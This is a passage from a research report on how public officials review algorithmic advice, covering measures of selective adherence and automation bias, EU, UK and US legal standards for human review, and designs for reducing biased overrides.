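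Combining the two rates solves much of this problem. If one group has a higher rate of inaccurate applications, officials who apply a single standard will uphold a larger share of the flags on that group, and a larger share of the upheld flags will prove right. If they uphold a larger share but a smaller share of those prove right, a higher rate of inaccuracy can't explain the difference. The biased office fits this pattern, since it upholds 52 percent of the flags on group B and only 46 percent of those prove right. In the even-handed office, both figures are higher for group B, so the test gives no evidence of a double standard.

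The test assumes, roughly, that cases are equally hard to judge in both groups. If group B's files contain less information, the test may wrongly flag officials who apply one standard to everyone. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. But officials may apply a double standard without any software, so the test can't show that they used algorithmic advice selectively.

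### Asking for a decision before the advice

To isolate the effect of advice, researchers can ask people to decide, show them the advice and let them decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this method. Many also reported how often people agreed with the advice or switched their answer after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither rate reflects whether the advice was right.

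Two newer measures, which 10 of the studies used in some form, do take account of it:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept / cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Suppose Tom intends to pay 100 honest applicants with foreign surnames and 100 with local ones, and then sees a wrong flag on every file. If he still pays 70 of the first group and 90 of the second, his self-reliance is 70 percent for applicants with foreign surnames and 90 percent for those with local ones. Since he had meant to pay all of them, the difference arose after he saw the flags.

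As in the West Point experiment, however, researchers cannot infer reliance when the first decision already agrees with the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out this gap. Selective adherence is a comparison between congruent and incongruent advice, so the method leaves out half of the comparison.

Asking Tom for probabilities instead of decisions shows how much weight he gives a flag. If a flag takes him from 20 to 50 percent on one file and from 60 to 86 percent on another, he has multiplied the odds by 4 both times. If it takes him from 20 to 33 percent and from 60 to 90 percent, he has multiplied them by 2 when the flag went against his initial view and by 6 when it matched it. Probabilities also show whether he was already close to refusing the applicants with foreign surnames, in which case a flag of equal weight would change more of his decisions about them.

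Asking people for their own opinion before they see the advice may itself change how they treat that advice. The teams in Douglas County had already decided when they opened the tool, and they tended to explain away scores that disagreed with them. These measures have also rarely been used to study officials, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants.

### Following advice in the wrong cases

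Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance using only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree:

reliance = P(final decision matches the advice | the advice differs from the person's own judgment)

They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. ("Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not treating people unfairly.)

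Suppose Tom and the software disagree about 100 files, and the software is right about 60 of them. An ideal official would follow it 60 times and decide 90 files correctly. Tom also follows it 60 times, but it is right in only 40 of those cases. He is also right on 20 of the files where he rejects its advice, so he decides 60 correctly, the same number as if he had always followed the software. Because his reliance is at the ideal level, the entire shortfall of 30 files is discrimination loss, meaning that he follows the advice on the wrong files, as could happen if he chose by surname.

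Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising them to trust it less would hardly have helped. Similarly, the bail judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but chose better cases to override.

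The ideal is hard to calculate when every case file is unique, because a model fitted to all of the outcomes can match each file to its own outcome and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit, which has this flaw, and a lower limit based on groups of similar cases. The two limits could be far apart when case files are long and varied.

### Varying the score at random

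Randomly varying the advice means officials don't have to make a first decision before seeing it. If similar files randomly get high or low scores, a difference in the decisions must come from the scores. But an agency can't deliberately show officials wrong scores, as Allegheny County did by accident.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem in a study at a highly selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. One model was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and for each applicant a random draw determined which model's score the admissions officers saw. Because the models were about equally accurate overall, no applicant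 received a score from a model known to be worse.

Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted, but officers, like the Dane County judges, might often have made the same decisions without seeing the scores. The scores' effect is easier to isolate among the 14,305 applicants whom the two models scored differently, by about two points on average. Showing the higher score raised these applicants' chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (p = .21).

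Lee and colleagues conclude that it made little difference which score officers saw, but the data are also consistent with a larger effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. An effect at the top of that range would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

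A researcher can test for selective adherence by comparing the effect of the score between groups. Seeing the higher score raised admission by 1.56 points for applicants from underrepresented minorities and by 0.25 points for everyone else. The 1.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so officers may have responded to the scores in the same way for both groups or quite differently.

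The design suits a decision with no single correct answer because it doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved admission. For the same reason, it can't show whether officers used the scores well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same result could have come from officers ignoring the scores, or from officers giving them real weight but discounting small differences. The experiment also measured only final decisions, so it can't show whether officers gave more weight to scores that matched their own opinion.

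Researchers can also look for sound judgment directly by testing whether officials use relevant information that the software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) does this for an algorithm-assisted advising program at a public university. According to Lee and colleagues, it estimates that advisers plausibly used such information to target about two thirds of their interventions. However, using information from outside the software does not guarantee sound judgment, because that information can include stereotypes.

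### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some measures depend on knowing whether the advice was right, but the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. This is called the selective labels problem. For instance, when a court detains a defendant, it cannot observe how that person would have behaved if released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show how randomization solves part of this problem. A harmful release is a visible error, while unnecessary cash bail is an invisible one. If *b* is the share of all defendants who would behave if released, then

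error rate = P(released and misbehaves) + [*b* − P(released and behaves)]

Nobody knows *b*, but if chance decides which cases come with a risk score, *b* should be the same with and without the score, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it.

For example, suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, 140 of those released misbehave and 560 behave. With the score, 120 misbehave and 580 behave. Judges who see the score therefore make 20 fewer harmful releases and set unnecessary bail for 20 fewer people, a total of 40 fewer errors, whatever *b* is. The calculation fails if the score affects defendants in some other way, for instance if judges tell defendants their scores and this changes how the defendants behave.

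Comparing the judge with the algorithm acting alone is harder because the algorithm would have released some people for whom the judge set bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range for the difference between the two. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges when the decision-maker knows things that aren't in the records.

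A single estimate also requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, those whose outcomes are missing resemble those whose outcomes are known. This comes close to assuming that the official has no useful judgment of his own. If Tom reads employers' letters and pays the applicants whose letters are convincing, the people he refuses differ from those he pays in ways the records don't show.

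### Outcome records that repeat the bias

Even complete records can mislead if officials' mistakes affect what is recorded. Suppose everyone in group A whom the biased office wrongly refuses appeals and wins, but only half of those wrongly refused in group B appeal. The office then records the other 140 wrongful refusals in group B as correct.

In the records, 440 of the 1,000 flags on group B now count as right instead of 300. Officials appear to have upheld 25 percent of the group's wrong flags instead of 40 percent, close to the 20 percent for group A. The share of upheld flags that appear to be right rises from 46 to 73 percent, higher than group A's 63 percent. Gaebler and Goel's test would then find no evidence of a double standard. The biased office would look much like the even-handed one because the people it treated worst were the least likely to complain.

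The same problem affects outcomes such as rearrest, which depends partly on where police patrol, and a child's removal from home, which the child protection agency helps to decide. Outcomes from an independent source, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial, are safer, though even those miss children whom nobody takes to a hospital. For benefits, a separate team could check a random sample of both paid and refused claims without seeing the flag or the first official's decision.

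### Goals that the score leaves out

An official can fully believe a score and still decide against it, as Virginia's judges may have done with young defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore caution against treating adherence as a measure of trust when the software predicts only one of the things that matter to the decision.

Costs can matter in the same way. If Tom compares the harm of each possible mistake, he should refuse a claim when the chance of inaccuracy exceeds

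*C*ᵣ / (*C*ᵣ + *C*ₚ)

where *C*ᵣ is the harm of refusing an honest applicant and *C*ₚ is the harm of paying an inaccurate claim. His usual threshold of 70 percent means that he considers a wrongful refusal about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If a family would lose its home without the benefit, he might consider a wrongful refusal twice as bad as usual, which raises the threshold to 82 percent. Given an 80 percent chance of inaccuracy, he would then pay this family and refuse another, without disagreeing with the software about either.

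A researcher who knew only the probabilities would find these decisions inconsistent. To judge them fairly, she would have to ask Tom what harm he was trying to avoid, preferably before he knew which families she was comparing. If he uses the higher threshold only for local families, even though foreign families would also lose their homes, the difference in harm can't justify his decisions.

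## What does the law ask of an official who reviews machine advice?

EU and UK data protection law mainly requires the official to have the power to change the outcome and to actually consider the case. US federal rules depend on how much the decision relies on the software's output. None of these tests compares how an official treats advice about different groups, so an official who adheres selectively can usually pass them.

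### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when national law authorizes the decision and protects the person's interests. Green points out that, read literally, the rule doesn't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement, so agencies have an incentive to add a person who approves everything.

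European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole. Their joint guidance requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to override the software, and must weigh its advice alongside all other relevant information. Green reads this and similar British guidance as treating a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often.

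In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might never have received a proper explanation, because Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

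After this ruling, a decision can count as automated even if a person signs it. In Nadia's city, the red flag itself might count as the decision if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone it marks. Extending the ruling this way is plausible but uncertain, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organizations, while the city both runs the software and employs Tom.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes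 as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty in Article 14 should fall on the public body that uses the system (the "deployer") instead of the provider, or at least on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and how much responsibility staff feel, all of which affect automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making reviewers aware of automation bias, although the article doesn't mention it.

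Article 14 doesn't mention selective adherence, and a warning about over-reliance could encourage it. If Tom learns that he should trust the software less, he may apply the lesson mainly to flags he already doubts. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will protect themselves by designing systems that push reviewers to discount the output too much. A reviewer who discounts every score equally may reject a lot of good advice, even though he isn't adhering selectively.

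A lawyer could argue that the article's second paragraph covers selective adherence, since it requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimize risks to fundamental rights. Freedom from discrimination is one of those rights, and a caseworker who corrects the software's mistakes only for applicants with local surnames puts it at risk. The duty to enable correct interpretation might help too, since a foreign name doesn't make a flag more reliable. But Tom's stereotype isn't a feature of the software, and both arguments stretch provisions that mainly concern how providers design and supply it.

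For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it. Separate checks do little to prevent errors caused by a stereotype that both people share.

Enforcing even the duty on automation bias would be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely proves a psychological bias and that rerunning the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps to see whether reviewers decided too quickly to have paid attention. Time stamps would be less useful for detecting selective adherence, because an official who spends ten minutes looking for reasons to reject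 an unwelcome flag would appear to have reviewed it carefully.

Experts would also need to know what the unbiased decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that considers its hiring software fair if it selects each group at a rate at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If the software picks 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 75 percent and it fails the test. But with ten men and ten women, the difference is one person, and a reviewer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair. She isn't bound by the provider's threshold because she has to apply discrimination law, which in the EU has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

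### When the EU duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to cover benefits software and similar systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it.

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
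| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities, already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

Nadia's city could therefore keep its present software, unchanged, until August 2030 before Article 14 applied to it. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The unfinished standards could still cover selective adherence.

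The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on staff training. Organizations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Another change may matter more for selective adherence. A public body needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether officials override flags more often for one ethnic group, but EU law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive data. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The EU has now extended this permission to deployers, and the regulation's preamble recognizes that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias. This gives a benefits office a legal way, but no obligation, to check its own caseworkers' decisions, at least if "bias" covers their overrides as well as the software's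 output.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

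Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22C requires an organization that makes such a decision to tell the person about it, and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review therefore both determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is a task that organizations must carry out to comply with data protection law.

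Oddly, this means Nadia has all the rights in Article 22C if the software refuses her benefit by itself, but none of them if Tom refuses it after properly reviewing her file, even if the software's flag persuaded him. She may still have an ordinary right of appeal against Tom's decision, but Article 22C does not entitle her to learn that software advised him.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", except that anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, specify what counts. In draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator lists what a reviewer should do or have:

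- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, because spot checks would leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The ICO also advises organizations to record how the reviewer was involved.

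The law requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could have intervened but never did, the decision would not count as entirely automated.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended a stricter test, though its recommendation does not bind courts. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee was concerned about independence from the machine, but "objective" could be read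 more broadly, because an official whose view comes from a stereotype is independent of the software but not objective.

### Huq's argument from Tameside

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that officials who rely on AI advice have a duty to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. Huq bases this duty on the ordinary rules for public decisions rather than on data protection law.

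The duty comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education minister ordered it to go ahead with the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools, because he thought it had too little time to select pupils fairly, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost in court. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them.

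A caseworker who refuses a benefit because software flagged the file may not know how often the software is wrong or whether its developers tested it on cases like this one. Huq argues that the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more it needs to know about the system that produced it.

Courts mainly let the authority decide how much inquiry the duty requires, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq answers that the existing standard can adapt, because what a rational official needs to know depends on the circumstances. Huq's approach keeps the law simple, but Nadia still has to show that the city was irrational, which is much harder than showing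 that it was careless.

Huq is arguing for how courts should apply the duty, and the judgments he relies on for its scope didn't concern AI. If courts accepted his argument, the duty would cover some selective adherence. Suppose Tom refuses Nadia without opening her employer's letter because the flag confirms his suspicion. He has arguably failed to inquire, whether he trusted the software or his own hunch. But the duty applies to one decision at a time. If Tom reads the file and still gives the letter less weight than he would if Nadia had a local surname, a court that looks only at her case has little reason to notice.

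### The American dispute over "a principal basis"

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. These include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

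The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this definition to keep several immigration enforcement tools out of the high-impact class, even though the memorandum presumes such tools to be high-impact. According to Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, the department justifies this by saying that its staff don't rely fully on the tools' output when making decisions. Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. She argues that people can't review an output without being influenced by it, because they can't unsee it and often can't tell what the software left out.

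That argument is too broad, because an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. In Dane County, for instance, seeing the risk score changed only about six bail decisions in a hundred. If any influence were enough, nearly every tool an official looks at would be high-impact.

Froude's main example is stronger. Towers along the border use AI software to detect people, vehicles and animals, and alert agents when the software has probably detected a person. DHS says the software "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

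The disagreement is partly about which decision matters. An agent who reaches the spot and questions someone decides whether to arrest based on what he finds there, but the decision to send him depended almost entirely on the alert. Froude thinks sending him is already significant, because even an encounter with agents can affect a migrant's rights and safety. On that view, human review of the arrest comes too late to keep the tool out of the high-impact class.

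The "principal basis" test also creates a perverse incentive, because frequent overrides are good evidence that an output isn't the principal basis for decisions. An agency whose staff ignore the software whenever it conflicts with their prejudices could cite those overrides to argue that it needs no safeguards.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can oversee algorithms well, but Green argues that the evidence is mostly against this. Police in London, for example, judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

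Part of the difficulty of reviewing machine advice is that agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green considers catching those mistakes harder than making the prediction unaided.

His second objection is that the rules do harm by making bad tools look safe. When Wisconsin's supreme court allowed risk scores at sentencing, it relied on judges' discretion to deal with the scores' errors. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then needs to be good enough to do so.

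The rules also move blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty face recognition match, the police chief blamed the detectives' "sloppy" work. Green blames the chief and the vendors, who chose to use a technology known to be inaccurate on Black faces in a city with a large Black population. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly describes large technology companies passing liability to the organizations that use their systems. If both are right, responsibility can pass from the developer to the agency and then to someone like Tom, who chose neither the software nor its threshold.

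Some public bodies share Green's concern. LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils, uses his phrase "a false sense of security" in *Humans in the Loop* to warn that councils may adopt riskier systems because they assume a human reviewer has dealt with the risk.

Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify in writing both the tool and the review before they use either. They would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since he thinks some uses, such as police face recognition, should be banned however accurate the software becomes. Next they would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the software. In the mixed cases,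 people should decide alone unless research shows that adding the software improves their decisions.

The agency would have to test the software together with its users, first laypeople and then practitioners, and keep monitoring both after launch. An elected body or the public would review the agency's report and could refuse approval. Green models this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

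### How well the criticism holds up

Green claims that people typically make decisions worse when they override algorithms. This is consistent with some later evidence, notably the finding that nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm that advised them. He also claims that judges override scores more harshly for Black defendants, but that claim rests partly on an early version of Albright's Kentucky study, and she later traced most of the racial gap to differences between judges.

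The field evidence from child protection is more favorable to human review. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors, though some of this apparent skill reflected unusually serious cases. Grimon and Mills's later trial in one Colorado county found signs that children came to less harm when workers could see a score and were free to reject it. Workers could help by combining the score sensibly with information it left out, even if they didn't predict better than the software.

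These findings count against a blanket assumption that review fails, but they do not refute Green's proposal, because he asks for such evidence. The child welfare tool that Grimon and Mills studied might well pass his first stage. It might be hard to show that the similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado, has any benefit, because high scores changed only two decisions in the screening meetings that researchers studied there.

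The tests Green recommends could, however, mislead. Testing laypeople first saves money, but their results may not apply to officials. In the Dutch teacher experiments, citizens and civil servants tended to respond in opposite ways when the teacher had a Moroccan name. A small agency may also never see enough wrong flags to detect a moderate difference between groups. It would then truthfully report that it had found no bias, and the council might approve the tool with the false sense of security that Green wants to prevent.

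### The official who overrides often

Suppose the software in Tom's office has improved so that only five in every 100 flags are wrong. Tom and a colleague, Eva, each receive 100 flags on applicants with foreign surnames and 100 on applicants with local ones.

| | Eva | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden, foreign surnames | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Wrong flags overridden, local surnames | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
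| Right flags overridden, foreign surnames | 0 of 95 | 1 of 95 |
| Right flags overridden, local surnames | 0 of 95 | 33 of 95 |
| Override rate | 5% | 20% |

Eva has made no mistakes in reviewing the flags. Tom has wrongly refused four honest applicants, all with foreign surnames, and paid 34 inaccurate claims, 33 of them from people with local surnames. A regulator who treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping would investigate Eva but not Tom.

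Tom would also appear to satisfy most of the ICO's criteria. He has the authority to change decisions before they take effect, and he often uses it. The regulator could object that he ignored relevant facts in some files, but only after reading those files.

The SCHUFA ruling may give some refused applicants grounds for a challenge. Tom follows 80 percent of the flags overall, but 98 percent of those on applicants with foreign surnames. A refused applicant with a foreign surname could argue that the office draws strongly on the software for people like her, so the decision is in effect automated. She would need the office's figures to show this, and agreement alone wouldn't prove reliance, since Tom might have refused the same people without any flag.

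Discrimination law applies more directly, since it forbids treating people worse because of their ethnic origin, whether or not software is involved. But Nadia knows only that Tom refused her. She would also need evidence of how he treated everyone else, which only the city can assemble. Green suggests that agencies track overrides for racial disparities, which would expose Tom's discrimination if the city also checked which flags were right.

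If Tom overrides the advice because of a hunch about short contracts rather than surnames, discrimination law may not help applicants unless the hunch disadvantages a protected group. An honest applicant with a short contract would have to use her ordinary right of appeal or, in Britain, persuade a court that the city had failed to inquire.

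## Which designs of human review reduce selective adherence?

Researchers have not yet shown that any design of human review reduces selective adherence among public officials. Most of the measures they have tested target automation bias, and one of these, asking officials to record their own judgment first, could make selective adherence worse. Planted test cases and audits by group are probably the best place to start, because they can at least reveal the problem.

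The table lists the measures in the order in which they would affect a case.

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | Trials with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgment first | Automation bias | No comparison with the reverse order |
| Explanations and warnings | Both | Explanations only, no clear effect |
| Withholding or adjusting advice | Both, in theory | Scores hidden at random, not selectively |
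| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Both | None found |
| Accountability announced in advance | Both | No effect in one survey, which involved no advice |
| Audits of overrides by group | Selective adherence | None found |
| Feedback on outcomes | Both | None found |
| Planted test cases | Both | None found |

### Recording a judgment before the advice

Suppose Tom, the benefits caseworker, has to enter "pay" or "refuse" on Nadia's file before the software shows him whether it has flagged her. He can still change his mind afterwards. This should reduce automation bias, because he has to read the payslips and the employer's letter without knowing the software's prediction. It should also prevent some omission errors, since he has to read them even if no flag appears.

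But officials can adhere selectively only when they already have an opinion, and this measure gives Tom one about every file. In the earlier example, he had no view on 900 of his 1,000 flagged files and followed the software. If he records a decision on every file, he will have a decision to defend on those 900 too.

Teams in Douglas County made an initial decision before seeing the score, then questioned only the scores that disagreed with it. Teams in the other Colorado county could see the score before they deliberated and seem to have used it better, but the counties also differed in other ways. A trial could settle whether the order matters by randomly assigning teams to see the score before or after they decide.

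Tom could instead record what he found. A form might ask which documents he opened and whether each one supports the application. He would then have read the employer's letter before seeing the flag, but he wouldn't have taken a position. Asking him for a probability instead of a decision might also help, because moving from 60 to 45 percent feels less like admitting a mistake than changing "refuse" to "pay".

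Recording Tom's judgment before he sees the flag is useful to the city, even if it makes him less willing to change his mind, because it shows what he would have done without the flag. The city could do this for only a random tenth of files.

### Warning people that the advice is biased

Explanations did not clearly change how much Dutch police officers trusted their software. In the experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre described earlier, Gaudeul and colleagues tested a stronger measure by telling one group of professionals that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. The participants worked in human resources and banking, not in public office.

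The applicants were 528 real members of the public who had each added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. For each applicant, the screen listed gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, with plus and minus signs showing how each had affected the AI's grade. A participant whose AI preferred a German man could therefore see that the man's gender and nationality had raised his grade.

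Participants followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases whether or not the AI was biased, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each choice was between two applicants, so choosing at random would have matched the advice half the time. In an early account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the advice.

Advice that influences people only weakly can still do harm if it usually favors the same group. Suppose advice makes people 5 percentage points more likely to choose the applicant it favors, and it favors the man in nine out of ten pairs of a man and a woman. Men's average chance of being chosen then rises by 4 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5), which gives them 40 more jobs in every thousand. This fits the finding that people advised by the biased AI discriminated against women and Italians even though they followed it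 only slightly more often than chance.

The warning may have failed partly because participants had a reason to accept the bias. They earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the biased model was more accurate. In the hiring task, it classified 91.3 percent of applicants correctly, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair model. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. Participants might have guessed that a model with more information would predict better.

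In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, because the warning stated that the advice could lead to discrimination but didn't include instructions for dealing with it. A benefits office could give caseworkers a much plainer instruction, such as never to count nationality against an applicant, but nobody knows whether that would work better.

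The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Participants working alone had tended to favor women, and the fair AI's advice weakened this tendency. Germans still tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones, even though the advice gave nationality no weight. EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

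### Withholding some of the advice

A public body can also choose the cases in which officials receive algorithmic advice. If officials receive no advice on a case, they can't follow it selectively. They may still be prejudiced, but they can't treat a flag from the software as confirmation.

The best evidence comes from an online hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024). In the game, 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. Participants could work out these rates from a chart of the whole applicant pool.

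The predictive version of the algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. Most advisory software works this way, and no algorithm with the same information could have decided better on its own. The complementary version left engineers out of its calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them whatever it recommended. The two versions disagreed about only one personality type, which reached the one-half threshold only because it included engineers. Two other versions withheld the recommendation for types where the participant's own knowledge was likely to be more useful.

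| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Predictive, sometimes withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, sometimes withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants given complementary advice overrode it more often than those given predictive advice, and made better decisions. They also did better than the best algorithm alone, which would have been right 76 percent of the time. Withholding some of the predictive advice seemed to help a little, but withholding some of the complementary advice did not. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with the partly withheld complementary advice, but McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that this version was too complicated.

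These participants were right to use the advice selectively, because they knew for certain that every engineer was good. Tom may be equally certain that foreign applicants cheat. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers who know little about how people will respond to advice should assume people are more likely to follow it where their own decisions are poor. This assumption fails for an official who holds a stereotype, because he resists correction on the files where he is most often wrong.

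Their model also shows why better advice can't help much in that situation. In simplified form,

benefit of a recommendation = chance that it changes the decision × average gain when it does

If Tom followed only advice that he would have acted on anyway, the first term would be zero, and no improvement to the software could raise it. Few officials go that far, but when an official has a strong opinion about a file, the first term may be close to zero. The city would then do better to change how the official reviews the advice than to improve the software.

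Withholding some advice also affects how people use the advice they still receive. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time. This helps if people had been ignoring good advice, but they may also rely more on incorrect flags.

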